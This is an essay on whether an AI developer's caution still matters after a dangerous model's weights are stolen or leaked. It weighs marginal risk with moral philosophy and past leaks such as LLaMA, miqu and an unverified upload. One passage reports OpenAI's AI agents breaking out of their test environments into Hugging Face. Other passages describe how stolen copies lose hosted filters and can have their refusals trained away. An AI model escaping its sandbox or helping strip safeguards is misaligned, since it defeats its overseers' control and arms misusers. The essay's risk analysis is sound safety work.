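# Whether a developer's restraint still matters once a dangerous model has leaked

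## How a model gets out and what its developer still controls

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text or completes tasks well, and nearly everything the model can do afterward depends on them. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model.

Most frontier companies, those whose models are among the most capable of their time, keep the model files on their own servers and sell the use of the models. For safety, a company may also decide not to release a model, offer it to a few organisations first, block certain requests, keep quiet about how the model works, or delay building the next one. "Restraint" covers all of these. Restraint matters most with dangerous models, such as one that could help a novice make a biological weapon or a criminal break into computer systems.

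Restraint is simplest when the developer controls every copy of a dangerous model. The developer loses that control once somebody steals the weights or posts them online. One argument is that further caution is then pointless because the capability has already leaked. The strength of that argument depends on what leaked, who has it and what the developer can still decide.

### What a thief gets from the weights

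*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why thieves would want a model's weights more than anything else its developer owns. The weights combine the expensive ingredients of a model, which are computing power, data and improvements in method. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights doesn't have to assemble those ingredients again, and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

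Running a large model is harder for most people than the half-cent figure suggests, because it takes a lot of hardware to produce even the first word. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2026, has 1.5 terabytes of weights, small enough to fit on a portable hard drive. But according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, mainly organisations with substantial computing infrastructure can run it, though some developers have done so on clusters of consumer graphics cards.

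### Safeguards around the model and inside it

Deployment is the step at which people outside the development team start to use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of arrangements. A developer can keep a model entirely to itself, let people use it through one application, such as a chatbot, or let other companies' software send requests to it. It can also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. In all these cases, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs, and users send text and receive text back. Alternatively, the developer can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

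As long as the weights stay on its servers, the developer can put protections around the model as well as inside it. The protections around it, called hosted safeguards, include filters that screen what users type and what the model produces, programs that monitor for signs of misuse, and staff who can check a customer's identity or close an account. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading American companies layer such measures "with mixed success" and have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

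Built-in safeguards are part of the weights. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, then train it again on the tricks that got past its earlier refusals. They can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, or try to make the model unlearn it afterwards. None of these methods is fully reliable. Bengio and colleagues mention one crowd-sourcing effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and a user can sometimes get a forbidden answer by splitting the question into harmless-looking parts. Developers therefore combine built-in safeguards with external ones, such as filters on the model's input and output.

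Someone who copies the weights gets the model without the filters, monitoring or account bans, since those are separate programs on the developer's machines. The copy keeps the model's refusals, but the new holder can train them away. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) called this much more damaging than the loss of intellectual property. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data did so.

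A model is harder to fine-tune for harmful uses if it never learned the relevant knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. A stolen copy may therefore keep some of its protection, and how much depends on decisions the developer made long before the theft.

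Developers can also control who gets a model and when. In a staged release, the developer gives the model first to a small group it has vetted, then to larger groups. The early users may find faults before millions of people run into them. If the model is good at finding security holes, they can also fix their own software before attackers have the same tool. Fortune (2026) reported that Mozilla did this in April 2026, using a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

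### Access, theft and leak

People use the word "leak" for at least three different events, and the developer is in a different position after each.

Unauthorised access means that outsiders use the model on the developer's or a partner's servers without permission, as happened with Mythos in April 2026 through a vendor's systems. The outsiders can use the model but don't have its weights. The hosted safeguards may still be running, and the developer can shut the intruders out once it notices them, or switch the model off. OpenAI switched a model off in July 2026, after its own AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" one of the models involved, an internal prototype. It could do this because it still controlled the prototype's weights.

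In a private theft, one actor, such as a government's intelligence service, or a small group takes a copy of the weights and keeps it private. The developer cannot control a copy running in somebody else's data centre or see the requests made to it, and may never learn that the copy exists. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give companies a reason to deploy their models safely.

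A public leak puts the weights where anyone can download them. The developer will usually hear about it quickly but can only partly contain it. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take copies down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but motivated people can still find copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere. The developer's position is then much like that of a company that published its weights on purpose. As Tse and colleagues describe, such a company cannot watch how people use the model, trace a particular misuse to its source, withdraw the model, or make anyone install a fix.

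| | Who holds the weights | Can the developer cut off use? | What can the developer know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | The developer and its partners | Yes, once it notices | Potentially a great deal, from its server records |
| Private theft | Also one thief, or a few | No | Perhaps nothing, including whether a theft took place |
| Public leak | Also anyone who downloads them | No, though platforms can make copies harder to find | That the weights are out, but little about who runs them or why |

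A case can only move down this table. A thief who has kept the weights private for a year can still publish them in an afternoon, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and then spread the unrestrained version at scale. Developers can make a stray copy recognisable by building a distinctive pattern into the weights or giving the model an identifying behaviour. According to Bengio and colleagues, making such marks survive later changes to the model is an open problem.

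A developer can also lose something short of the weights to a rival. In distillation, the rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Training methods can also leak. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judge them far harder to contain than weights because they are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

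### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Two reports appear to disagree. Bengio and colleagues write that, as of December 2025, there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". Yet in 2024 RAND counted one leading model, "and arguably two", as "irreversibly leaked".

The two reports are probably counting different things, and if so, both are right. Judging by the news stories in its footnote, RAND had in mind Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* recounts that Meta was giving LLaMA to people who applied through an online form when a user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download it. It looks like someone who had been allowed to have a copy passed it on, without a break-in. Bengio and colleagues name "theft or leakage" as two ways for closed weights to get out, but their statement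 about the record covers only theft.

A developer can't retrieve leaked weights, whether a trusted tester passed them on or a spy copied them, so the distinction makes little difference to what the developer should do next. It does matter when designing a staged release. Meta gave its applicants the file itself, whereas a tester who can only use a model on Anthropic's servers has no file to pass on, and Anthropic can cancel the tester's login.

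No company or government appears to have confirmed a theft of frontier weights in 2026, as of early December. Reported thefts and alleged attempts have involved other information. Intruders got into an internal OpenAI forum in 2023 and took details of how the company designs its technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). In 2026, US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer who, they allege, hid a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

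The clean record is only mildly reassuring. A public leak is hard to miss, so it is fairly safe to conclude that nobody has posted the weights of a leading closed model publicly in the past year. A private theft could stay hidden, because the thief has every reason to keep quiet and the victim may not know about it or may not say so. OpenAI, for example, told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion, but the public learned of it from the press a year later.

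There is also little reason to think the defences would have stopped a determined government. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on the problem, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier companies were only then approaching the level of security that holds off organised criminals and disloyal employees. Protection against a state that makes the company a priority target was two levels higher. Those estimates were informal and are now a year and a half old. Still, "no confirmed theft" describes only what has become public, and it does not establish how many copies exist.

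### What the developer can still decide

After any of these losses, the developer keeps its copy of the model, its servers, its staff and its plans, so it still has five choices to make.

1. **Whether to release the model.** The developer can keep the model for internal use, or decline to offer it to the public, even though somebody else now has a copy. Some companies had rules for withholding models before any leak was in question. In the summary by Bengio and colleagues, Meta's safety framework says that the company will not release a model in its "high" risk category.

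2. **Whether to keep the safeguards.** If it does offer the model, it can go on running the filters, monitoring and identity checks on the version it hosts, and it can go on training refusals into later versions.

3. **Whether to continue a staged release.** A leak may come when only a few dozen organisations have access. The developer can hold to its timetable, speed it up, or open the model to everyone at once.

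4. **Whether to withhold information.** This includes the architecture, the training methods, any security holes that the model has found in other people's software, and whatever the developer knows about getting round the model's safeguards. A person who holds the weights does not automatically have all of this.

5. **Whether to slow the next model.** The developer can delay training a more capable successor, or stop for a time. OpenAI's framework, again as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, calls for a halt to further development at its "critical" risk level until safeguards and security meet a set standard.

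A company can make these decisions separately. It could abandon its staged release timetable and keep every filter, or release the leaked model to everyone and still delay its successor by a year.

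## The argument that restraint becomes pointless after a leak

A developer that has lost the weights of a dangerous model can make a case for giving up its other precautions too:

1. The people who would misuse the model can now get it.
2. Nothing the developer does changes what those people can do.
3. Restraint has costs, which fall mostly on defenders and honest users.
4. An act that adds no harm is not wrong.

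Therefore the developer should drop the restraint.

The argument is strongest when restraint keeps a model away from people who would use it for defense. Mozilla, for example, used the Mythos preview to fix security holes in Firefox. Suppose a thief had copied such a model a month earlier, and the developer had responded by cancelling every preview. The thief would have kept looking for holes in Firefox while Mozilla lost a good way of finding them first, so cancelling the previews would have been worse than doing nothing.

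The argument has a gap because "the people who would misuse the model" can mean all of them or some of them. After most leaks only "some" is true, but premise 2 requires "all", because the developer's choices still affect anyone who can't get or run the stolen copy. If dropping the restraint would add even a little harm, premise 4 doesn't apply, and the developer has to weigh that harm against the costs in premise 3. Release may still be the better choice, but deciding that requires an estimate of the added harm, which the four premises leave out.

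### Marginal risk

In AI policy, this added harm is usually called marginal risk, meaning the harm beyond what would have happened without the action. The idea comes up most often in debates about open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging such models by the risk they add to that of existing technology. For example, if the concern is that an open model will explain how to grow a pathogen, an assessment should first establish how much of that information people can already find with a search engine.

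*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing how much risk open models add. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, reviews existing defences, presents the evidence that publishing the weights adds to the risk, assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found too little evidence in existing research on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons to say how much risk open models added. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk as still unclear.

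The approach still gained wide support. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, described a high-level consensus in favour of it. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology all recommended it when the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked for comments on open weights. The approach is attractive because it would be odd to restrict an open model for a danger that a closed model or a textbook poses just as much.

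NTIA also applied the idea to weights that are already public. In deciding whether to restrict future models, it counted only the risks they would add to those of models already widely released, since it is difficult to "un-release" weights. But it warned that this approach "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" because equally unsafe systems exist. That warning applies to the argument that a further release of a leaked model adds nothing because nobody can recall the leaked copy. Tse and colleagues also attach a condition. They call the added risk minimal if a model merely repeats capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere", which isn't true of a model that has leaked only to a spy agency's servers.

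The size of a marginal risk also depends on the baseline the analyst measures it against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world with only the technology of 2023 and a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. According to the paper, developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The argument from a leak uses the second, with the stolen copy added.

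A baseline that moves with each new model can hide a large change. Suppose each new model enables 5% more people to carry out a given attack than its predecessor did. No single release looks alarming, but ten raise the number of capable attackers by 63%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that people can gradually come to treat intolerable risks as normal in this way. A developer that compares its release with a leaked model will find little added risk partly because the leak has already raised the baseline.

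### Counting the people a release would add

A small calculation shows how much depends on the kind of leak. All the numbers in it are invented.

Take N = 1,000 people who would misuse a certain model if they could. A share L of them can obtain the leaked copy and run it. A share S would succeed in misusing the model through the developer's own service, if the developer opened it to the public. Assume that the service would add nothing for people who already run the copy. That leaves N(1 − L) people without it, so the number whom a release newly enables is

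N × (1 − L) × S.

Suppose S is 0.6 if the service has no safeguards and 0.05 if it has filters, monitoring and account bans. Even without safeguards, S is below 1 because some people would fail for lack of skill or patience.

| What has happened | L | Newly enabled without safeguards | Newly enabled with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0 | 600 | 50 |
| Private theft | 0.01 | 594 | about 50 |
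| Public leak of a very large model | 0.2 | 480 | 40 |
| Public leak of a small model | 0.9 | 60 | 5 |

The very large model gets a low L because few people have the hardware to run it, though the share may rise with time.

A private theft hardly changes the developer's situation. Opening the model to everyone without safeguards would have enabled 600 misusers before the theft and enables 594 after it. Even when a very large model is free to download, the developer's decision still affects hundreds of people. Premise 2 is strictly true only if every would-be misuser can run the copy (L = 1) or the safeguards never fail (S = 0). If the safeguards never fail, a release with safeguards would have been just as harmless before the leak.

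The leak can still be a good reason for a developer to change its decision. Suppose a developer thought that the benefits of releasing a small model without safeguards did not justify enabling 600 misusers. After a public leak, the release would have the same benefits but enable only 60 more misusers. The developer might reasonably agree to it now without having decided that restraint is pointless.

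A developer that decides to release its model because of the leak still has a separate decision to make about the safeguards, and the leak gives it much less reason to remove them. In every row of the table, the safeguards stop eleven out of every twelve people whom an open service would newly enable. After the leak of the very large model, that is 440 people.

The formula may overstate the danger of release because it assumes that people who can run the leaked copy are no better than anyone else at beating the safeguards. In practice, the skills probably go together. In the case of the very large model, 200 of the 1,000 people can run the copy, and 50 could get past the safeguards. The formula places 40 of those 50 among the people who can't run the copy. If 40 of them are instead among the 200 who can, a release with safeguards newly enables only 10 people. This strengthens the case for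 a release with safeguards but does little for one without them, because the safeguards would mostly stop people who have no other way to use the model.

### When a few people account for most of the harm

Expected harm is a better measure than the number of people, which gives a bored teenager the same weight as a government's hacking unit. It multiplies the damage a person might do by the chance that they will do it.

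Suppose that only ten of the 1,000 potential misusers stole the model, and that these ten account for 90% of the expected harm that all 1,000 would do if they had it. An unprotected release would enable 60% of the other 990, who account for the remaining 10%, and so add 6% of the total expected harm. Those newly enabled people are 59% of all the misusers, so counting people overstates the value of withholding the model by a factor of about ten. A release with safeguards would add about half a percent of the total.

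This is the best answer to the table that a supporter of the argument can give, but it works only if the dangerous few already have the copy. The result is very different if one of the ten stole it and kept it private. If each of the ten accounts for 9% of the expected harm, an unprotected release would enable 60% of the other nine as well, adding about 55% of the total expected harm.

A thief capable of stealing the model may also not be the one who would use it to cause a particular harm. An intelligence service that wants to read a foreign ministry's mail has no obvious use for a plague, and its having the weights doesn't help a group that does. The developer therefore has to ask, for each kind of harm, who would commit it and whether they have the model. Companies are often vague about who the attacker would be. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises industry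 thresholds for not specifying whether they concern a novice or an expert.

### "If I don't, somebody else will"

Even if premises 1 to 3 were true, the conclusion would still depend on premise 4. That premise comes naturally to consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences alone. As the philosopher Frank Jackson put it, in a line quoted in Barry and Øverland's *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, "the morality of an action depends on the difference it makes".

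The argument is also a familiar excuse. Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who thinks it would be better if nobody developed chemical weapons, but takes a job developing them because somebody else would otherwise do so. Glover pointed out that if this is a good defence, it is hard to find an evil job that it wouldn't cover, since somebody else would always be willing to work as a hired killer or police torturer.

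Yet Glover was a consequentialist, and he didn't reject the premise. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, says he held that an act isn't wrong if it would really make no difference. But Glover doubted that such acts are common. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might never have done. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite.

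He admitted that these side effects don't settle every case. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. It would have mattered far more if somebody like Bertrand Russell had taken it, because people paid attention to him. A frontier developer is closer to Russell's position, because rivals, customers and governments watch what it does.

Glover gave special attention to side effects that feed on themselves, which he called spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. AI safeguards could weaken in the same way. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some AI companies' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. If a company drops its filters because a thief has its weights, a rival may then drop its own,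 even though nobody has stolen the rival's model. The calculation above leaves out the people whom the rival's model would then help to do harm. It is uncertain how readily companies would follow one another, but the first company's decision should take this possibility into account.

A consequentialist can accept all of these objections, since each points to a further consequence. Bernard Williams wanted a different kind of objection. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), he imagined George, a young chemist in poor health who can't find work and has small children to support. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will probably pursue the work with greater zeal.

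Williams argued that utilitarians, who want the best total outcome for everyone, should easily conclude that George must take the job. He doubted that the answer could be so obvious. He thought utilitarian reasoning left out the idea that people are responsible for their own acts in a way they aren't for anyone else's. He connected this idea with integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions he lives by, and a utilitarian would have him set it aside as soon as another person's plans made that useful.

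An obvious reply is that George is squeamish and wants to keep his hands clean at other people's expense. Williams answered that this begs the question. George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong and isn't, to him, just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false. Glover was only partly persuaded and replied that moral feelings can be mistaken, and that people can correct them without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by animal experiments, for example, may think about what medicine gains from them and decide that the revulsion was excessive.

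George's case applies imperfectly to AI. A company may not have convictions in the sense Williams had in mind, but its engineers do, and one whose manager asks for the filters on a dangerous model to be removed is in much the same position as George. Refusal is easier to defend for the developer than for George, because a more zealous chemist would take George's place, while nobody more zealous would release the developer's model in its place. Apart from what defenders lose, the developer's refusal leaves things as they were after the leak. Williams could also ignore the example George would set, because George is not a public enough figure, but a frontier developer can't assume that its own example won't matter.

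In another of Williams's cases, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, and offers to spare nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. Williams wrote that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. A developer makes a similar claim when it says a thief has left it no alternative but to release its model. The theft may give it a reason to release the model, but the developer still makes the decision.

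### Harm with more than one cause

Premise 4 is hard to defend when several people cause the same harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither gunman made a difference, given what the other did. If an act that adds no harm can't be wrong, then neither gunman did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

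A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, gives the example of three AI developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%, and with only two developers it would still be 96%. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing would lower the risk by only about three percentage points, even though the three together are responsible for all of it.

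Parfit didn't think that everyone involved in such a case acts wrongly, and how he distinguished those who do from those who don't matters for a developer after a leak. He compared two cases in which X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes.

In one case, Y kills the man painlessly before X's poison works, and would have killed him even without the poison. In the other, Y can save a third person's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man at once. Y goes ahead because the man is already dying. Parfit judged that Y acts wrongly in the first case and rightly in the second. He proposed that the people responsible are the smallest group who, had they all acted differently, would have prevented any harm. That group is X and Y together in the first case, but X alone in the second, because Y would not have acted without the poison.

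Parfit's reasoning would support a release by a developer that acts only because the weights are already everywhere, and does so to help defenders. That developer resembles the Y who saves a life. A developer that was going to release the model anyway and now uses the leak as an excuse resembles the other Y, and shares responsibility with the thief. Outsiders can sometimes tell the two apart by checking what the company had planned before the leak, because if it had already fixed the launch date, the leak isn't why it launched.

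Parfit (1988), in the rough draft *What We Together Do*, took back part of this. He now thought consequentialists could explain these cases without appealing to groups if they asked what each person had reason to believe. The right choice in practice is the one with the best expected result, which counts each possible effect in proportion to its probability. If an act has a 50% chance of saving twenty lives and a 20% chance of costing five, its expected value is 10 − 1 = 9 lives. A gunman who doesn't know about the other has good reason to expect his shot to kill. Two gunmen who plan the shooting together have each made it more likely that the other will fire.

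This version is harder on developers, because they seldom know how far a leak has spread. Using the invented numbers again, suppose a company is 95% sure that every would-be misuser has a working copy, and thinks there is a 5% chance that one thief is keeping it private. An unprotected release would newly enable nobody in the first case and 594 people in the second, so the expected number is about 30. The company may decide that the benefits justify this, but it can't claim that the release adds no risk.

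The argument also can't dismiss a small probability when the harm could be enormous. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gives the example of a nuclear engineer, for whom it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not about the same chance of killing a million. A harm can also be large in total but too thinly spread for anyone to notice. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits each used to steal one villager's lunch. After having moral doubts, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's plate. No villager can detect what any one bandit has taken, but all of the villagers still go hungry. If a release added one in 100,000 to each of 100 million people's chance of being defrauded, none of them could notice the change, but there would be about 1,000 more victims.

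An example from Barry and Øverland helps clarify the phrase "already out". Robinson lives on an island in a lake, and 51 people shovel garden waste into the water. The lake rises and he drowns. In one version, he would have lived if one of them, Tom, had held back. In another, the other 50 shovel in enough waste to drown him whatever Tom does. In the last, Tom adds his waste after Robinson is dead.

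A leak gives people the means to do harm, but the attacks are still to come. Calling a dangerous capability "already out" wrongly suggests the last version, in which the harm is over and Tom can do as he likes. If some would-be attackers lack a working copy, the developer's release may make the difference, as Tom's waste does in the first version. If they all have one, the developer is like Tom in the middle version, adding to a cause that was already sufficient.

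People disagree about that middle version. A sceptic says that Tom does nothing wrong, since Robinson is no worse off, and that we feel uncomfortable because in real life we can rarely be sure that an act makes no difference. Barry and Øverland raise a problem for this position, though they don't claim to refute it. If someone could still rescue Robinson by imposing a burden on the people with shovels, it would seem fair to make them bear more than a passer-by. The sceptic has to deny this or explain why people who did nothing wrong should bear more.

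### If the added harm really is zero

The argument is strongest when everyone who would misuse the model has a working copy, no rival will react to what the developer does, and the developer knows all this. The developer needs to be strict about whether it really does know. Glover discussed the worry that most people reason about consequences crudely and in their own favour, and a company that earns money from every user has an obvious motive to decide that its release is harmless.

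Most of the objections fail in this case. Those based on side effects, spirals, small chances and thinly spread harms all depend on harm that the developer overlooked, and here there is none. Parfit's appeal to groups still counts against a developer that would have released the model anyway, but he later gave up that appeal. On a strictly consequentialist view, if the release also helps defenders, the developer ought to release the model.

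Williams's objection still stands, because it never depended on George making a difference. Glover discussed a similar objection, which he named after Alexander Solzhenitsyn. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person could let the lie come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. A developer might similarly say that others may arm criminals but it will not. Glover answered with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an angel is pulling a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks. Glover thought that people could be too possessive about their own virtue. He argued that we may admire someone who refuses to take part and still think that refusing was the wrong decision.

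A developer can also still be complicit in misuse after a leak. People are complicit in a wrong when they take part in it, for instance by supplying the means, even if the wrongdoer could have found those means elsewhere. If a customer tells a shopkeeper whom he plans to stab, the shopkeeper shouldn't sell him a knife, even if the shop next door will. Philosophers disagree about what makes this wrong. *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues that when an act makes no difference, its wrongness depends on the intentions of the person acting. On that account, a company that reopens a leaked model to help hospitals protect their networks may do nothing wrong, but a company acts wrongly if it reopens the model to collect subscription fees from people it knows are criminals. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* defends a version of Parfit's original idea that gives no moral weight to mere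 participation. A consequentialist will say that taking part harms nobody here, though it may still be useful to blame people who are willing to do it, since their help might make a difference next time.

Fairness is a more practical objection. Glover borrowed an example in which eight people push a car uphill when six would be enough. If one of them stops, the car still moves, but the others have to push harder and have a right to complain. Similarly, a developer that drops its safeguards after a leak may add no danger to the public but still take customers from rivals that keep paying for safeguards. A consequentialist can also count the burden on those rivals, and might find it smaller than the benefit to defenders.

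The surviving objections are reasons to weigh against premise 3 rather than a ban, and their weight depends on what the developer wants to do. They count for a good deal against a company that switches off its filters to win customers, but for much less against one that gives a leaked model to the people who have to defend hospitals from it. Glover's story about the onion applies to a company that refuses to give them the model in order to avoid complicity.

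## How quickly a leaked model reaches people who can use it

The argument against restraint starts from the claim that the people who would misuse a leaked model can now get it. After downloading the file, they still have to check whether it is genuine, find enough hardware, get the model running, adapt it if it refuses their requests, and have the skill to do harm with its answers. After Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, hobbyists managed every step except the last within two weeks. But the smallest LLaMA fitted on a laptop, while today's most capable models need racks of specialised chips.

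### Three early leaks

NovelAI, an American company that sells AI-written stories, launched an anime image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, intruders got into its code repositories. Its software and models soon appeared online as a torrent, a download that users pass to one another without a central server. The image model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, whose weights had been public since August, so hobbyists already had free software that could run it on a gaming graphics card. Within days, that software also supported the stolen model's extra features. Hobbyists went on to blend the stolen model into free models. NovelAI kept selling its service and later released better generators.

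LLaMA was a language model, and many more people wanted it:

- 24 February 2023: Meta announces LLaMA in four sizes and invites researchers to apply for the weights.
- 3 March: A 4chan user posts a torrent.
- 10 March: The programmer Georgi Gerganov publishes llama.cpp, free software that runs the smallest LLaMA on a MacBook. It stores each weight in about four bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file from 13 gigabytes to about four.
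- 13 March: Researchers at Stanford announce Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that follows instructions. They put the cost at under $600.
- Late March: Meta sends GitHub a takedown notice against a tool for downloading the weights.
- 18 July: Meta publishes the weights of Llama 2 and lets most companies use them commercially.

The Stanford researchers were academics, the people Meta had meant to reach. But they also published their training data and code. Within days another programmer had repeated the work in a few hours on one consumer graphics card, and anyone with the leaked weights could do the same.

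Meta kept its application process and asked platforms to remove copies, but this didn't visibly slow development, and copies stayed online. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), includes a timeline of open-weight models that still links the first LLaMA to a copy on Hugging Face, under an account that isn't Meta's.

In the third leak, on 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. The files were already compressed and in the format that llama.cpp reads, so people with a powerful desktop computer could try the model the same day. Its answers closely resembled those of a model that Mistral offered only through its own servers. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old, watermarked model. He didn't demand its removal, and suggested on its page that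 the uploader might credit Mistral. In February the company launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, and didn't release its weights.

The time between a model's upload and its first use at home fell from about a week for LLaMA to less than a day for miqu, because the software that hobbyists had written for one leak also worked for the next. None of the three developers did much to slow the copying, but NovelAI and Mistral kept control of their next models, which had not leaked.

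### Copying is quick and checking is slow

Copying still takes very little time. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in an update. According to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), the leak exposed around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files, but no model weights. Somebody pointed it out on X, and GitHub users had reportedly made about a thousand copies by the time takedown notices went out. According to Lead Stories' *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code* (2026), news reports of a takedown request appeared the next day. Anthropic had already confirmed the leak.

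In November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, posted a page called *numbat* that claimed to offer an unfinished copy of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model, taken partway through training. The page described a model with about 14 trillion parameters (weights), stored in 772 pieces totalling 7.72 terabytes. burner22 listed only the first piece and told readers to be patient about the others.

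burner22's evidence is weak. The name "numbat" appears in the leaked Claude Code files as the codename of an unreleased model, but anyone could have read it there since March. The other evidence on the page is that the files are consistent with one another, but a careful forgery full of meaningless numbers would be too.

Hugging Face's label, which gave the model 6.8 trillion parameters, doesn't confirm the uploader's claim either. Hugging Face takes its count from the description at the start of each file and never reads the weights, as the creator of *vacuum-16t* showed by uploading an empty "16.5-trillion-parameter" model. The 6.8 trillion figure is also about half of what the uploader claimed, perhaps because the files pack two weights into each byte.

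Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed that the upload on the numbat page is genuine, and by early December no one had publicly proved whether it was. The page still recorded 5,846 downloads in a month.

People can test such a file by running it to see how good the model is, but that takes nearly as much hardware as misusing it. The developer can check more easily if it gave the model an identifying behaviour, such as the response to a secret passphrase that Banerjee proposes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*. But the developer may not want to announce the result, because if it confirms a leak, everyone will know that the file is worth running. It can't safely deny every fake either, since people would then take its silence about a later upload as confirmation. Mensch could be open about miqu because Mistral had already moved on to better models.

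A company that dropped its safeguards because of the numbat upload might be responding to a leak that never happened. Outsiders may have to wait much longer to find out whether a dangerous model has leaked than the three days it took with miqu.

### Hardware, adaptation and skill

The models in this table differ far more in the hardware they need than in how hard they are to download. The download times assume a connection of one gigabit per second, and the last row uses the uploader's description of numbat.

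| Model | Size of the file | Download time | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LLaMA (2023) | 13 gigabytes | 2 minutes | A laptop, after compression |
| miqu (2024) | Up to about 49 gigabytes | 7 minutes | A powerful desktop computer |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 1.5 terabytes | 3 hours | A cluster of graphics cards or servers |
| numbat (unverified) | 7.72 terabytes | 17 hours | About 85 data-centre chips |

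The 85 chips are Amazon's Trainium2, and burner22 wrote that it would take that many just to hold the weights. The number is plausible, since each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory and 81 of them would hold 7.72 terabytes with almost no room to spare. Compressing the weights to four bits, which let people run LLaMA on laptops, wouldn't help because the numbat files are already in that format. Further compression might be possible, but it usually makes a model worse.

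Renting the chips is less expensive than their number suggests. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 85 chips would cost $255 an hour, or about $6,100 a day. A criminal group could keep paying that, though a teenager couldn't. The group would still have to find a cloud company willing to rent it the machines, and it would need engineers who can run a model across dozens of chips.

Most people who use large open-weight models avoid these difficulties by paying a hosting company to run the model. A leaked model has fewer hosts because reputable companies have good reason not to sell access to stolen property. When the numbat page showed 5,846 downloads, no hosting company on Hugging Face offered the model.

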